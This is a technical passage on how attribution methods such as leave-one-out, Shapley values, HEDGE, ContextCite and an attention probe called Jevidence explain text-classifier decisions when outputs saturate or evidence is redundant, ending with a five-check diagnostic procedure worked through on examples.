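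Part of the improvement could come from the measurement, because recalibration can make the probability fall faster even when the ranking stays the same. In Example A, removing "superb" and "moving" leaves 88% of the original probability at a temperature of 1 and 69% at a temperature of 3. Scafarto and colleagues checked for this with random rankings and found similar curves before and after calibration, so the measurement is less likely to explain the whole gain.

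Calibration can also push probabilities towards one. Delaunay found that models with at least four billion parameters were mildly underconfident on the three-option triage questions. Tev1-4B was right in 98% of cases, and temperature scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.108 to 0.015 by making it more confident. A well-calibrated classifier that is right 999 times in 1,000 returns probabilities averaging about 0.999, where the curve is nearly flat.

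## Which methods find evidence that single removals miss?

Changing the output scale can't show what either refund phrase contributes in Example R, so an explainer also has to query the classifier on messages that lack the other phrase.

Shapley values use such messages by adding the elements to an empty text in every possible order and averaging each element's effect. If "my money back" comes first, it raises the log-odds from −3 to 5, and "please refund me" then adds nothing. In the opposite order, "please refund me" produces the whole increase. Each phrase therefore has an average effect of (8 + 0)/2 = 4.

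The values would also be 4 and 4 if each phrase added 4 units regardless of the other. The interaction index that Delaunay used distinguishes the two cases. It is 5 − 5 − 5 + (−3) = −8 for Example R, but zero when each phrase independently adds 4 units.

These scores change if the message repeats its evidence more often. Suppose it contains $k$ interchangeable phrases, any of which raises the log-odds from −3 to 5. A phrase raises the log-odds in an ordering only if it comes before all the others, so its Shapley value is $8/k$. If an explainer removes each element at random half the time, a phrase changes the log-odds only when all the others are missing, so its average effect is $8/2^{k-1}$.

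| Copies | Leave-one-out score | Average effect, others missing half the time | Shapley value | Effect on its own | Interaction index of two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 8 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8 | −2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 8 | −0.89 |

The last column shows the Shapley version of the index. With ten copies, each phrase has a Shapley value of 0.8, so a word that adds 1 unit to the log-odds and has no copies would rank above all ten, even though the phrases together contribute 8.

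### Scoring an element on its own

Gu and Tresp proposed contextual prediction difference analysis, which tests each element without any of the others. It gives the classifier only element $j$ and measures how far the output $f(x_j)$ falls short of the output $f(x)$ for the full input. It then divides this shortfall equally among the other $n-1$ elements. An element's score is the sum of the shares it receives:

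$$r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{f(x) - f(x_j)}{n-1}$$

In their example, the output is the maximum of three features with values 1, 1 and 0. The first or second feature alone gives the full output of 1, so neither leaves a shortfall. The third alone gives 0, which leaves a shortfall of 1 that the first two features share equally. The scores are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whereas removing one feature at a time gave zero for all three.

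The irrelevant feature scores exactly zero only because there is one such feature. With the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33, since each irrelevant feature receives a share of the other's shortfall. The ranking is still correct, because the method always ranks elements by the output each produces on its own.

That ranking fails for elements that affect the output only in combination. If a classifier returns the minimum of the first two features, neither has any effect alone, and for the values 1, 1 and 0 all three features score 1. The method also gives no new information when an input has only two elements, because showing the classifier one of them is the same as removing the other.

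For photographs, Gu and Tresp crop a small square, enlarge it to the network's input size and classify it, then repeat this every five pixels across the image. This marked the tiger in a photograph where the removal method had marked the surrounding grass. With VGG16 as the network, it took 43 seconds per image, compared with 87 minutes for the removal method. It needs a classifier that can recognise an enlarged crop, and Gu and Tresp consider it unsuitable for networks trained on handwritten digits.

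Another comparison, on 1,000 images, measured the fall in log-odds after erasing a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the position each method scored highest. The contextual method produced a larger fall than LIME or the older removal method. But erasing one small patch is a single removal, so this test can't show whether a method has found redundant evidence.

### Every subset of a short text

Brom and Weigang queried the classifier on every subset of a short text's units and calculated exact scores from the log-odds, an approach they call a coalition game. They treated each word as a unit in texts of up to eight words and cut longer texts into eight spans of nearly equal length.

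The exact calculation took a median of 64 queries per decision, which corresponds to six units. Estimating the Shapley values with KernelSHAP took 514 queries in their set-up, so the exact calculation takes fewer queries for texts this short.

They also tested how complex the interactions were by fitting the log-odds of all the subsets with one term for each unit and one for each pair. In four configurations of Laya, the fit explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variance, above the 60% criterion they had set in advance. Interactions among three or more units therefore accounted for little of the variance.

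A model that fits well overall can still be wrong about the full text. With three interchangeable phrases, the log-odds are 5 if at least one is present and −3 if all are missing. The best-fitting model with single and pair terms predicts −2 with no phrase, 4 with one, 6 with two and 4 with three. It explains 86% of the variance, but it predicts that deleting one of the three phrases raises the log-odds by 2, when they actually stay at 5. This may be one reason why the intervals Brom and Weigang calculated from a similar model missed so many leave-one-out effects, even on unrounded probabilities.

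Next, they compared six ways of ordering the units for removal. For each order, they removed the units one by one, added up the drops in log-odds from the full text after each step, and calculated what share of all possible orders did worse. On Jev, the exact Shapley order beat 94% to 96% of possible orders on average, compared with the 71% to 75% already reported for leave-one-out. The Shapley order was ahead in all six comparisons on Laya and Jev, by 5 to 23 percentage points.

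In five of the six comparisons, the Shapley order also beat the order by each unit's individual effect, which is the ranking Gu and Tresp's method would give. The Shapley order beat KernelSHAP by only about one point. The methods ranked similarly when Brom and Weigang replaced words instead of deleting them. However, their measure gives higher scores when the log-odds fall early and does not record when the class changes, so a high-scoring order may still not lead to the smallest counterfactual set.

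### Planted words with a known role

Brom and Weigang also tested whether explainers could detect redundancy. They inserted five invented words into Laya's Portuguese training texts and set the labels to match. One word determined a class by itself, either of two others was enough to indicate a second class, and the last two indicated a third class only when both were present. Laya learned to predict all three classes almost perfectly.

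Each explainer then had to label the evidence as unique, redundant, only effective together or none of these. The F1 score combines how many of the labels an explainer gives are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages this over the four labels. The results for the redundant words were:

| Method | Probabilities | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | two decimals | 0.901 |
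| HEDGE | two decimals | 0.889 |
| Leave-one-out score minus effect on its own | two decimals | 0.773 |
| Exact interaction terms, starting from the empty text | unrounded | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model with units and pairs | two decimals | 0.300 |

The two best methods worked despite the rounding, so they should also work with an interface such as Jev's. The exact terms did worse even though they used unrounded probabilities. Those terms depend on how the classifier responds to nearly empty texts, while the Shapley index averages over many combinations of the other units. Brom and Weigang suspect that the Bayesian model performed so poorly because rounding left its pair terms too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

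The third method needs only 18 queries for eight units, compared with 256 for the first. The queries are the full text, the empty text, each unit alone, and the full text with each unit removed in turn. In Example R, the method gives 0 − 8 = −8 for each phrase, the same as the interaction index.

The test does not settle how well these methods recognise the other kinds of evidence, because Laya made the right predictions without learning the intended rules. Brom and Weigang checked whether the exact interaction terms had the pattern that each rule implies. The terms had that pattern in every text with the redundant words, but in only 35% to 38% of texts with the unique word and 3% to 6% of texts with the pair meant to work only together. Each word of that pair moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4 on its own. An explainer could therefore describe Laya correctly and still get the wrong label.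 Delaunay's audit, in which the question states the rule, is better evidence on words that only work together.

### HEDGE: splitting a text at its weakest interaction

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, introduced HEDGE, which splits a text step by step into phrases and then words. At each step it considers every possible cut in every current span and makes the cut with the lowest interaction score between the two halves. For two halves $j_1$ and $j_2$, the score is

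$$\phi = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j_1,j_2\}) - v(S \cup \{j_1\}) - v(S \cup \{j_2\}) + v(S)\big]$$

where $v$ is the probability of the predicted class, $S$ runs over subsets of the neighbouring spans, and $M$ counts those neighbours plus the two halves. Using only neighbours keeps the cost down. With two of them, each possible cut takes 16 queries however long the text is. The disadvantage is that HEDGE can compare two distant phrases only while one span still contains both.

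HEDGE scores each resulting span's importance by running the classifier on that span alone and subtracting the probability of the strongest rival class from that of the predicted class. In the film review "a waste of good performance", which a classifier labeled negative, HEDGE identified "waste of good" as the strongest evidence for that label, even though the word "good" sounds like praise.

HEDGE suits redundant evidence. The formula treats a strongly negative interaction as the weakest one, so HEDGE would first split Example R between the two refund phrases. It would then test each phrase alone and give both high scores.

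Chen and colleagues tested the word rankings by deleting the top fifth of the words. For a BERT classifier on short film reviews, this lowered the probability by 0.479 with HEDGE and by 0.464 with leave-one-out scores. The gap was wider on longer reviews, with drops of 0.411 and 0.335. Longer reviews probably repeat their opinions more often, which would explain the wider gap, but the study did not test this. Leave-one-out sometimes did better when they deleted only a few words, as expected, because such a test favours a ranking based on removing one word.

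### ContextCite: a sparse model of random removals

Testing every subset becomes impractical because each additional unit doubles the number of queries. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets, which would take nearly seven hours to test on the fastest model in Delaunay's audit. Grouping the words into longer spans reduces the number of subsets but can hide redundancy. If both refund phrases are in the same span, deleting it changes the decision without showing that either phrase alone would have been enough.

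Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for longer documents that uses a sample of subsets. They wanted to know which sentences of a document led a language model to write a particular statement. ContextCite keeps or removes each sentence at random with equal probability, records the log-odds of the original statement, and repeats this $m$ times. It then fits a linear model:

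$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(y_j - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

Here $y_j$ is the log-odds for altered document $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if that document contains sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\beta_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The last term penalises large weights and makes many of them exactly zero, so the model is sparse.

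Sparsity lets ContextCite use fewer queries than there are sentences. In one example, a language model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence document. ContextCite used 32 altered versions of the document, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. ContextCite gave large weights to two sentences, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

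Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 altered documents to match or beat leave-one-out and several methods based on attention, gradients or similarity on three datasets and two language models. They justified the sparse model by showing that few sentences are usually relevant to a statement. But they counted a sentence as relevant only if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two, so their count leaves out redundant evidence.

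Like LIME, ContextCite can miss evidence that is repeated many times. If a refund phrase appears five times, only about one of 32 altered documents would lack all five copies, so the penalty could easily reduce their weights to zero. ContextCite also has no pair terms, so it can't distinguish two interchangeable phrases from two that each add 4 units.

### Jevidence: learning from single removals

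Cheng and colleagues took a different approach in November 2026. Jevidence removes parts of documents only during training, and later explains each decision from the pass that produced it. It uses attention weights, which say how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given position. The method works as follows:

1. For 44,747 training questions, remove one unit of the document at a time, such as a sentence or table row, and record the drop $d_j$ in the probability of the predicted answer.
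2. For every unit and selected attention head, add up the attention that the unit receives from the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its decision. Do the same for the average of a few positions just before it.
3. Fit one weight per attention feature so that the weighted sums $s_j = \theta^\top b_j$ correlate as closely as possible with the drops $d_j$ within each question, where $b_j$ holds the attention features of unit $j$.

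This kind of simple linear model on a network's internal values is called a linear probe. It needs no human labels. The correlation ignores the size of the drops, so a question whose largest drop is 0.001 counts as much as one whose largest drop is 0.5. This avoids the problem of scores shrinking near a probability of one, but removing redundant evidence still produces drops close to zero.

The test used 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. These are the percentages of questions for which each method's top-ranked unit matched a marked passage. ContextCite used 128 altered documents per question:

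| Model | Jevidence | ContextCite | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Large | 90.3 | 86.4 | 78.4 |
| Jeff-1.1-Medium | 89.4 | 82.8 | 75.0 |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | 85.1 | 87.1 | 80.4 |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B | 88.8 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.9 | 79.2 | 62.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 89.0 | 74.6 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.9 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.8 | 71.7 | 66.3 |

The Jeff models are typed decision models, and the other four are ordinary language models that choose between the permitted answers. Jevidence did best on six of the eight models. It added 2% to 7% to the time for a decision. ContextCite took 68 to 88 times as long as Jevidence, and leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long.

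Jevidence's results can depend heavily on one setting, the number of positions before the last one. On the financial questions, it matched the marked passage in 69.3% of cases for Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B with eight positions and in 93.5% with seven. ContextCite's lead on that model came entirely from those questions.

Removing several units together did not always help. On Jeff-1.1-Large, KernelSHAP matched the marked passages in 62.6% of questions, well below leave-one-out. It had 32 samples for documents with a median of 36 units, and its default settings gave nonzero scores to at most ten units.

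Jevidence beats the leave-one-out scores it learned from, probably because the same weights apply to all questions. When a fact appears only once, the probe learns from its removal which attention pattern goes with useful evidence. The model probably attends to repeated facts in a similar way, so the probe can identify those too. Cheng and colleagues found a much larger advantage over leave-one-out on questions where no single marked unit had a noticeable effect, which fits this explanation.

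They also traced where the improvement came from, starting with an earlier attention-based method, AT2, and averaging over all eight models:

| Change, added to the ones before | Questions with a match |
|---|---|
| AT2 | 46.8% |
| Use only layers that can attend to the whole text | 56.0% |
| Train on removals of one unit, not half the tokens at random | 63.1% |
| Measure the drop in probability, not log-odds | 63.1% |
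| Read the attention before the last position, not at it | 83.5% |
| Read both, with separate weights (Jevidence) | 85.4% |

Most of the gain came from reading the attention at different positions. Switching from log-odds to probabilities made no difference. Training on single removals worked better than training on joint ones, but that step also replaced scattered tokens with whole sentences and table rows, so it does not isolate the effect of joint removal.

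### Evidence for the answer or causes of the decision?

A passage that a person marks as evidence may have had no influence on the model, so these percentages do not measure faithfulness. The problem is clearest when the model is wrong. For Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B, Jevidence's top unit matched a marked passage in 90.2% of questions the model answered correctly and 77.6% of those it got wrong. When the model was wrong, Jevidence usually found support for an answer the model did not give, and the model may have misread or ignored that passage.

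Cheng and colleagues say they intended to find the passages that help answer the question, whatever the model decides, and not the causes of its output. Human annotation is a reasonable standard for that goal, but leave-one-out's lower score against it does not prove that the method explains the model less well. Some of its misses come from redundant evidence, and others may correctly reflect that the model did not use the passage that annotators marked.

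In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked models whether a proposed figure was the right answer to a question about a financial report, and then replaced the figure with a wrong one or with the letter x. Jevidence still ranked the marked passages highly, while leave-one-out did so much less often. The researchers count Jevidence's result as robustness, but a model can reject "x" without using the report, and then a faithful explanation should give every passage a low score.

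Knowing which sentences led a model to its answer is especially useful when those sentences do not support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a language model only the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest for an answer the model had given, and asked it whether the answer was correct. The model detected its own errors better than when it had the whole document.

Jevidence could still help find causes by selecting which units to test. An explainer could take the eight top-ranked units, remove the rest of the document and query the model on all 256 subsets of those eight. This would show how the eight units interact. One more query, with those eight removed and everything else kept, would show whether the model makes the same decision without them.

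## How can one tell that saturation has spoiled an explanation?

When every word of a text scores near zero, the scores alone do not show whether they are correct or leave out evidence that the decision depends on. The simplest warning sign would be a high predicted probability. If confident decisions reliably had worse explanations, a user could distrust every explanation of a decision with a probability above, say, 0.99.

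### Do confident decisions have worse explanations?

Brom and Weigang tested this on 1,000 user requests per language. They ranked the words of each request by leave-one-out score, removed them from highest to lowest, and recorded the probability of the original decision as a fraction of its starting value. The area under the resulting curve is small if the probability drops early, so a smaller area means a more faithful explanation. They then correlated the area with the decision's probability on the full request.

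| Version of Laya | Language | Area, ranked order | Area, random order | Correlation between probability and ranked area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 0.631 | 0.790 | +0.25 |
| Multilingual | Portuguese | 0.490 | 0.675 | −0.38 |
| Multilingual | English | 0.514 | 0.693 | −0.13 |
| English | English | 0.555 | 0.723 | +0.09 |

The rankings beat random order in all four configurations, so they are informative on average. A positive correlation means that confident decisions tend to have less faithful explanations, as one would expect if saturation were the main problem. Only the fine-tuned version has a clearly positive correlation, and the same model had the strongest negative correlation before fine-tuning.

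Part of each correlation may come from the way Brom and Weigang calculated the area. With five options, a model that has lost all its evidence gives each option a probability of about 0.2 on average. A probability that started at 0.4 then falls to half its starting value, while one that started at 0.99 falls to about a fifth. The less confident decision therefore gets the larger area even if both rankings are perfect, which pushes the correlation below zero. Brom and Weigang acknowledge that the correlation is partly mechanical when the starting probabilities are close to one, and that the narrow range of those probabilities also weakens it.

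Redundant evidence distorts the area under the deletion curve too. If a request consists of ten interchangeable phrases, the probability stays high until the last one is removed, whatever the order, so the area is close to one for every ranking. A large area can therefore reflect a robust decision rather than a poor explanation.

Brom and Weigang's percentile measure avoids both problems because it compares an order only with the other possible orders for the same request. By this measure, Shapley orders became slightly more faithful as the log-odds rose, for two versions of Laya in both languages. The percentile rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per unit of log-odds. Going from a probability of 0.9 to 0.9999 adds about seven units, which corresponds to a rise of about three to seven points. The average percentile was already 93 to 95. For Jev, they could use only the 207 to 284 requests per comparison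 whose probabilities did not round to 1.00, and the direction was clear in only one of four comparisons.

Users can't rely on either result to pick trustworthy explanations by their probability. The correlation with the area changes sign when the same model is fine-tuned, so users would have to measure faithfulness on their own model to learn the sign. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in rank. The trend for Shapley orders is more consistent in direction, but it is too small to separate good explanations from bad ones. The two Portuguese requests described earlier had similar probabilities, 0.997 and 0.9999, but their areas were 0.05 and 0.998.

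The probability is much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Brom and Weigang's tests, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one in 80% to 96% of comparisons. But a model can be right for reasons that a leave-one-out score misses.

Some interfaces also return a "confidence" value, which adds no independent information. For $k$ options and a top probability $p$, Jev returns

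$$\frac{kp - 1}{k - 1}$$

With five options, a top probability of 0.97 becomes a confidence value of 0.9625. Delaunay likewise found that the open models' runtime calculates its confidence value by a fixed rescaling of the top probability. Laya calculates one of its confidence values from the entropy instead. With three or more options, this value can rank decisions differently from the top probability, but it still depends only on the returned probabilities, not on the words that led to them.

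The evidence is equally mixed for language models that explain themselves in words. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations were more useful for predicting a model's behaviour when the model stated high confidence, but this held consistently only for the large proprietary models. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) examined chains of thought and found that less faithful answers came with greater uncertainty (correlations of 0.33 to 0.80), but a measure of faithfulness for the whole chain had no clear link to uncertainty.

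### Sorting decisions by what moves them

Removing the evidence in different combinations reveals more than the probability does. Cheng and colleagues used this approach to find out why Jevidence, their attention-based probe, matched human-marked passages more often than the leave-one-out scores it had learned from. For each of their 3,279 questions, they compared the effects of deleting each unit, deleting all the marked units, keeping only the marked units, and deleting the whole document. They then put each question in the first group whose condition it met:

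| Group | Condition |
|---|---|
| One marked unit moves the probability | Deleting a single marked unit lowers it by at least 0.05 |
| Only all marked units together move it | No single marked unit does, but deleting all of them does |
| Unmarked units also hold the evidence | Deleting all marked units lowers it by less than 0.05; the marked units alone preserve the answer with at least half its probability; deleting the document changes the answer |
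| The document is not needed | All remaining questions |

Leave-one-out finds the marked passages nearly as well as Jevidence when removing a single unit visibly changes the probability, but much less well when no single removal does. In the group where one marked unit moves the probability, it trailed Jevidence by 1.2 percentage points on the typed decision model Jeff-1.1-Large and by 4.6 on the language model Gemma-4-31B. In the other groups, it trailed by 20 to 30 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and by 34 to 42 on Gemma-4-31B.

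These gaps measure agreement with human annotators, not faithfulness. When the model does not need the document, a leave-one-out score of zero is correct.

The threshold of 0.05 also fails to separate redundant evidence from output saturation. Removing a unit meets the threshold if it lowers the log-odds by 0.2 when the starting probability is 0.5, but it has to lower them by 6.3 when the starting probability is 0.9999. If the marked evidence were the three positive words in Example A and the two phrases in Example R, both decisions would fall into the group that changes only under joint removal. Yet removing "superb" alone has a large effect on the log-odds, while removing either refund phrase alone does not. To tell these cases apart, one has to measure the single removals in log-odds as well.

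The name of the last group is also too specific, because the group contains every question that met none of the other conditions. Suppose a model answered from a passage that no annotator had marked, and could not have answered from the marked passages alone. Deleting the marked passages would have no effect, and keeping only those passages would not preserve the answer. The question would be classed as not needing the document, even though deleting the whole document might change the answer. Testing the model without any text is safer.

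### The empty-input test

This test takes one extra query, with an empty text and the same question and options. The match of 41.9% reported earlier for the fine-tuned version of Laya has a 95% interval from 38.8% to 45.0%. Chance would give 20%, so sampling error does not explain the difference.

Fine-tuning appears to have taught the model which intents are common. Given an empty text, the model chose the most frequent of the five intents in 14.7% of cases before fine-tuning and 65.7% after. The share of requests it answered correctly without their text rose from 18% to 42%.

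On a harder version of the questions, with wrong options drawn from similar topics, two fine-tuned versions of Laya still answered 44% and 37% correctly from an empty text. They led Jev by 4.0 and 3.9 points on the questions they had answered correctly from the empty text, and by about zero on the rest. Brom and Weigang conclude that the fine-tuned models had learned how often each intent occurs, not how to read the requests better.

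A match on a single decision is weak evidence because a match occurs by chance one time in five. If decisions independent of the text always match and the others match 20% of the time, an overall match rate of 41.9% would mean that about 27% of the decisions are independent of the text.

The predicted class is also a coarse measure. A model might choose "refund" with a probability of 0.4 for an empty message and 0.9999 for the full one. The decision is the same, but the text has added about 9.6 units of log-odds, so an explainer should record the log-odds of the original class as well. Because empty text is an unusual input, it also helps to repeat the test with unrelated text of normal length.

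### Five checks

Together, these tests give a short procedure for a decision whose scores all look negligible:

1. Check the precision. Find out how many digits the interface returns and how much the answer varies when the same query is repeated. If the full text reads exactly 1 or 1.00, the data may not bound the effect of an element at all.
2. Remove each element on its own and record the fall in log-odds. Note the largest fall and the sum of all the falls.
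3. Remove everything and record the total fall in log-odds.
4. Keep only the suspected evidence, first all of it and then each piece alone.
5. Remove all the suspected evidence together, then smaller groups of it, and note when the decision changes.

Comparing steps 2 and 3 separates the three causes of small scores. If the elements contribute independently, the single falls add up to the total:

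$$\sum_i \big[\ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus i)\big] = \ell(x) - \ell(\varnothing)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-odds of the original class and $\varnothing$ is the empty text. If both sides are large but the probability barely moves, the output is saturated. If the sum is far below the total, the text contains redundant evidence. If the total is close to zero, the decision hardly depends on the text.

A sum above the total is a sign that some elements only work together. But the two effects can cancel. Suppose a message has two interchangeable phrases, either of which supplies the same 8 units, and two other phrases that add 8 units only as a pair. Removing each phrase alone produces falls of 0, 0, 8 and 8, which sum to the total of 16 even though none of the phrases contributes independently. The joint removals in step 5 would reveal this.

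Step 2 can also make the usual scores for evaluating explanations fail. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one such score, faithfulness correlation, which is computed by removing random sets of elements of a fixed size and correlating the fall in the output with the sum of the values the explanation gave the removed elements. The correlation is undefined if the output never changes, as happens in Example R for every possible explanation when each set has one element. Cheng and colleagues excluded questions with constant drops when training their probe, which also relies on a correlation. A missing faithfulness score is therefore a reason to try removing larger sets.

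An explanation can pass step 4 too easily. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) distinguishes evidence that preserves a decision whatever else is deleted from the input from evidence that preserves it in every input containing that evidence. The first requirement is strictly weaker. For example, suppose a classifier labels a network of points and lines "loop-free". Deleting parts of the network can never create a loop, so any single point passes the deletion test, even though it explains nothing about the label. Keeping only the suspected evidence tests just one of the possible deletions, so it is a weaker test still. The result means little if an empty text gets the same decision.

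An explanation can also fail step 4 because the model needs surrounding context. *CoverSynth* (2026) gave a language model only the evidence marked for each question. This was enough for a correct answer in just 61% of cases on TechQA, a set of questions written by people. A failure at this step is a reason to add context and test again before rejecting the suspected evidence.

Step 5 requires a list of suspects, which can come from a method that averages over many removals or from a probe such as Jevidence. The explainer should also look for copies of the same fact. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a program could find these copies. Masking the ones it found closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking all the annotated ones. A simpler rule that masked every occurrence of a key string changed at least as many answers, but it masked three times the area. Removing the same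 amount of unrelated text is a useful control, since any large deletion can disturb a classifier.

### The checks on Examples A and R

The table shows the results of the checks for both examples and for the earlier classifier that predicts "refund" for almost any message. All values are log-odds. The suspected features are the three positive words in Example A and the two phrases in the other cases.

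| Check | Example A | Example R | Classifier that hardly uses the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest fall from one removal | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum of the falls from single removals | 9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fall when everything is removed | 9 | 8 | 0.2 |
| One suspect kept alone | 2.5 to 4 | 5 | 4.9 |
| All suspects removed | −0.5 | −3 | 4.8 |

In Example A, the falls in log-odds from removing each word alone add up to the total fall, and the largest is almost half of it. The near-zero changes in probability came from the softmax. An accurate report would read: "'Superb' contributed 4 units of log-odds, 'moving' 3 and 'funny' 2.5, while 'long' counted slightly against the decision. Any of the three positive words would have been enough alone, and the decision changes only if all three are removed." It would be wrong to report that no word mattered just because no single removal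 lowered the probability by more than 0.007.

This report needs to give probabilities to about five decimal places. With two, as shown earlier, removing a single word changes the reported probability only when that word is "superb". Removing two words at a time is still informative at that precision. The probability is 0.88 without "superb" and "moving", 0.92 without "superb" and "funny", and 0.97 without "moving" and "funny". The report could then say that the decision depends on the three words together and that "moving" matters more than "funny" when "superb" is missing. It could not give the size of each word's effect in the full review.

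In Example R, the drops in log-odds from single removals add up to zero, but removing everything lowers the log-odds by 8. The report would read: "The decision depends on the customer's request for a refund, which appears in two phrases. Either phrase is enough, and removing both changes the decision." It should not name one phrase as the source, because the classifier gives the same output whichever phrase is left.

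Testing only one copy can cause problems in practice. Yuan and colleagues describe EVICT, a method that masks the part of a document that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking does not change it. In Example R, EVICT would reject a decision that depends entirely on the message. EVICT's developers list duplicated evidence as a case where their test fails.

For the classifier in the last column, the small scores are correct. The report would read: "The message hardly affected this decision. Without either phrase, the classifier still predicts 'refund' with a probability of 0.992." The checks do not show why the classifier prefers "refund", which would require evidence about its training, such as the intent frequencies that Brom and Weigang examined.

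Any of these reports should also name the model version, because a unit's effect can change between versions even when the decision stays the same. Jev 1.13 and 1.14 made the same decision on about 99% of Brom and Weigang's requests. But for 13% of the units in Portuguese and 10% in English, the ranges of possible effects in the two versions did not overlap, so the effect had certainly changed.
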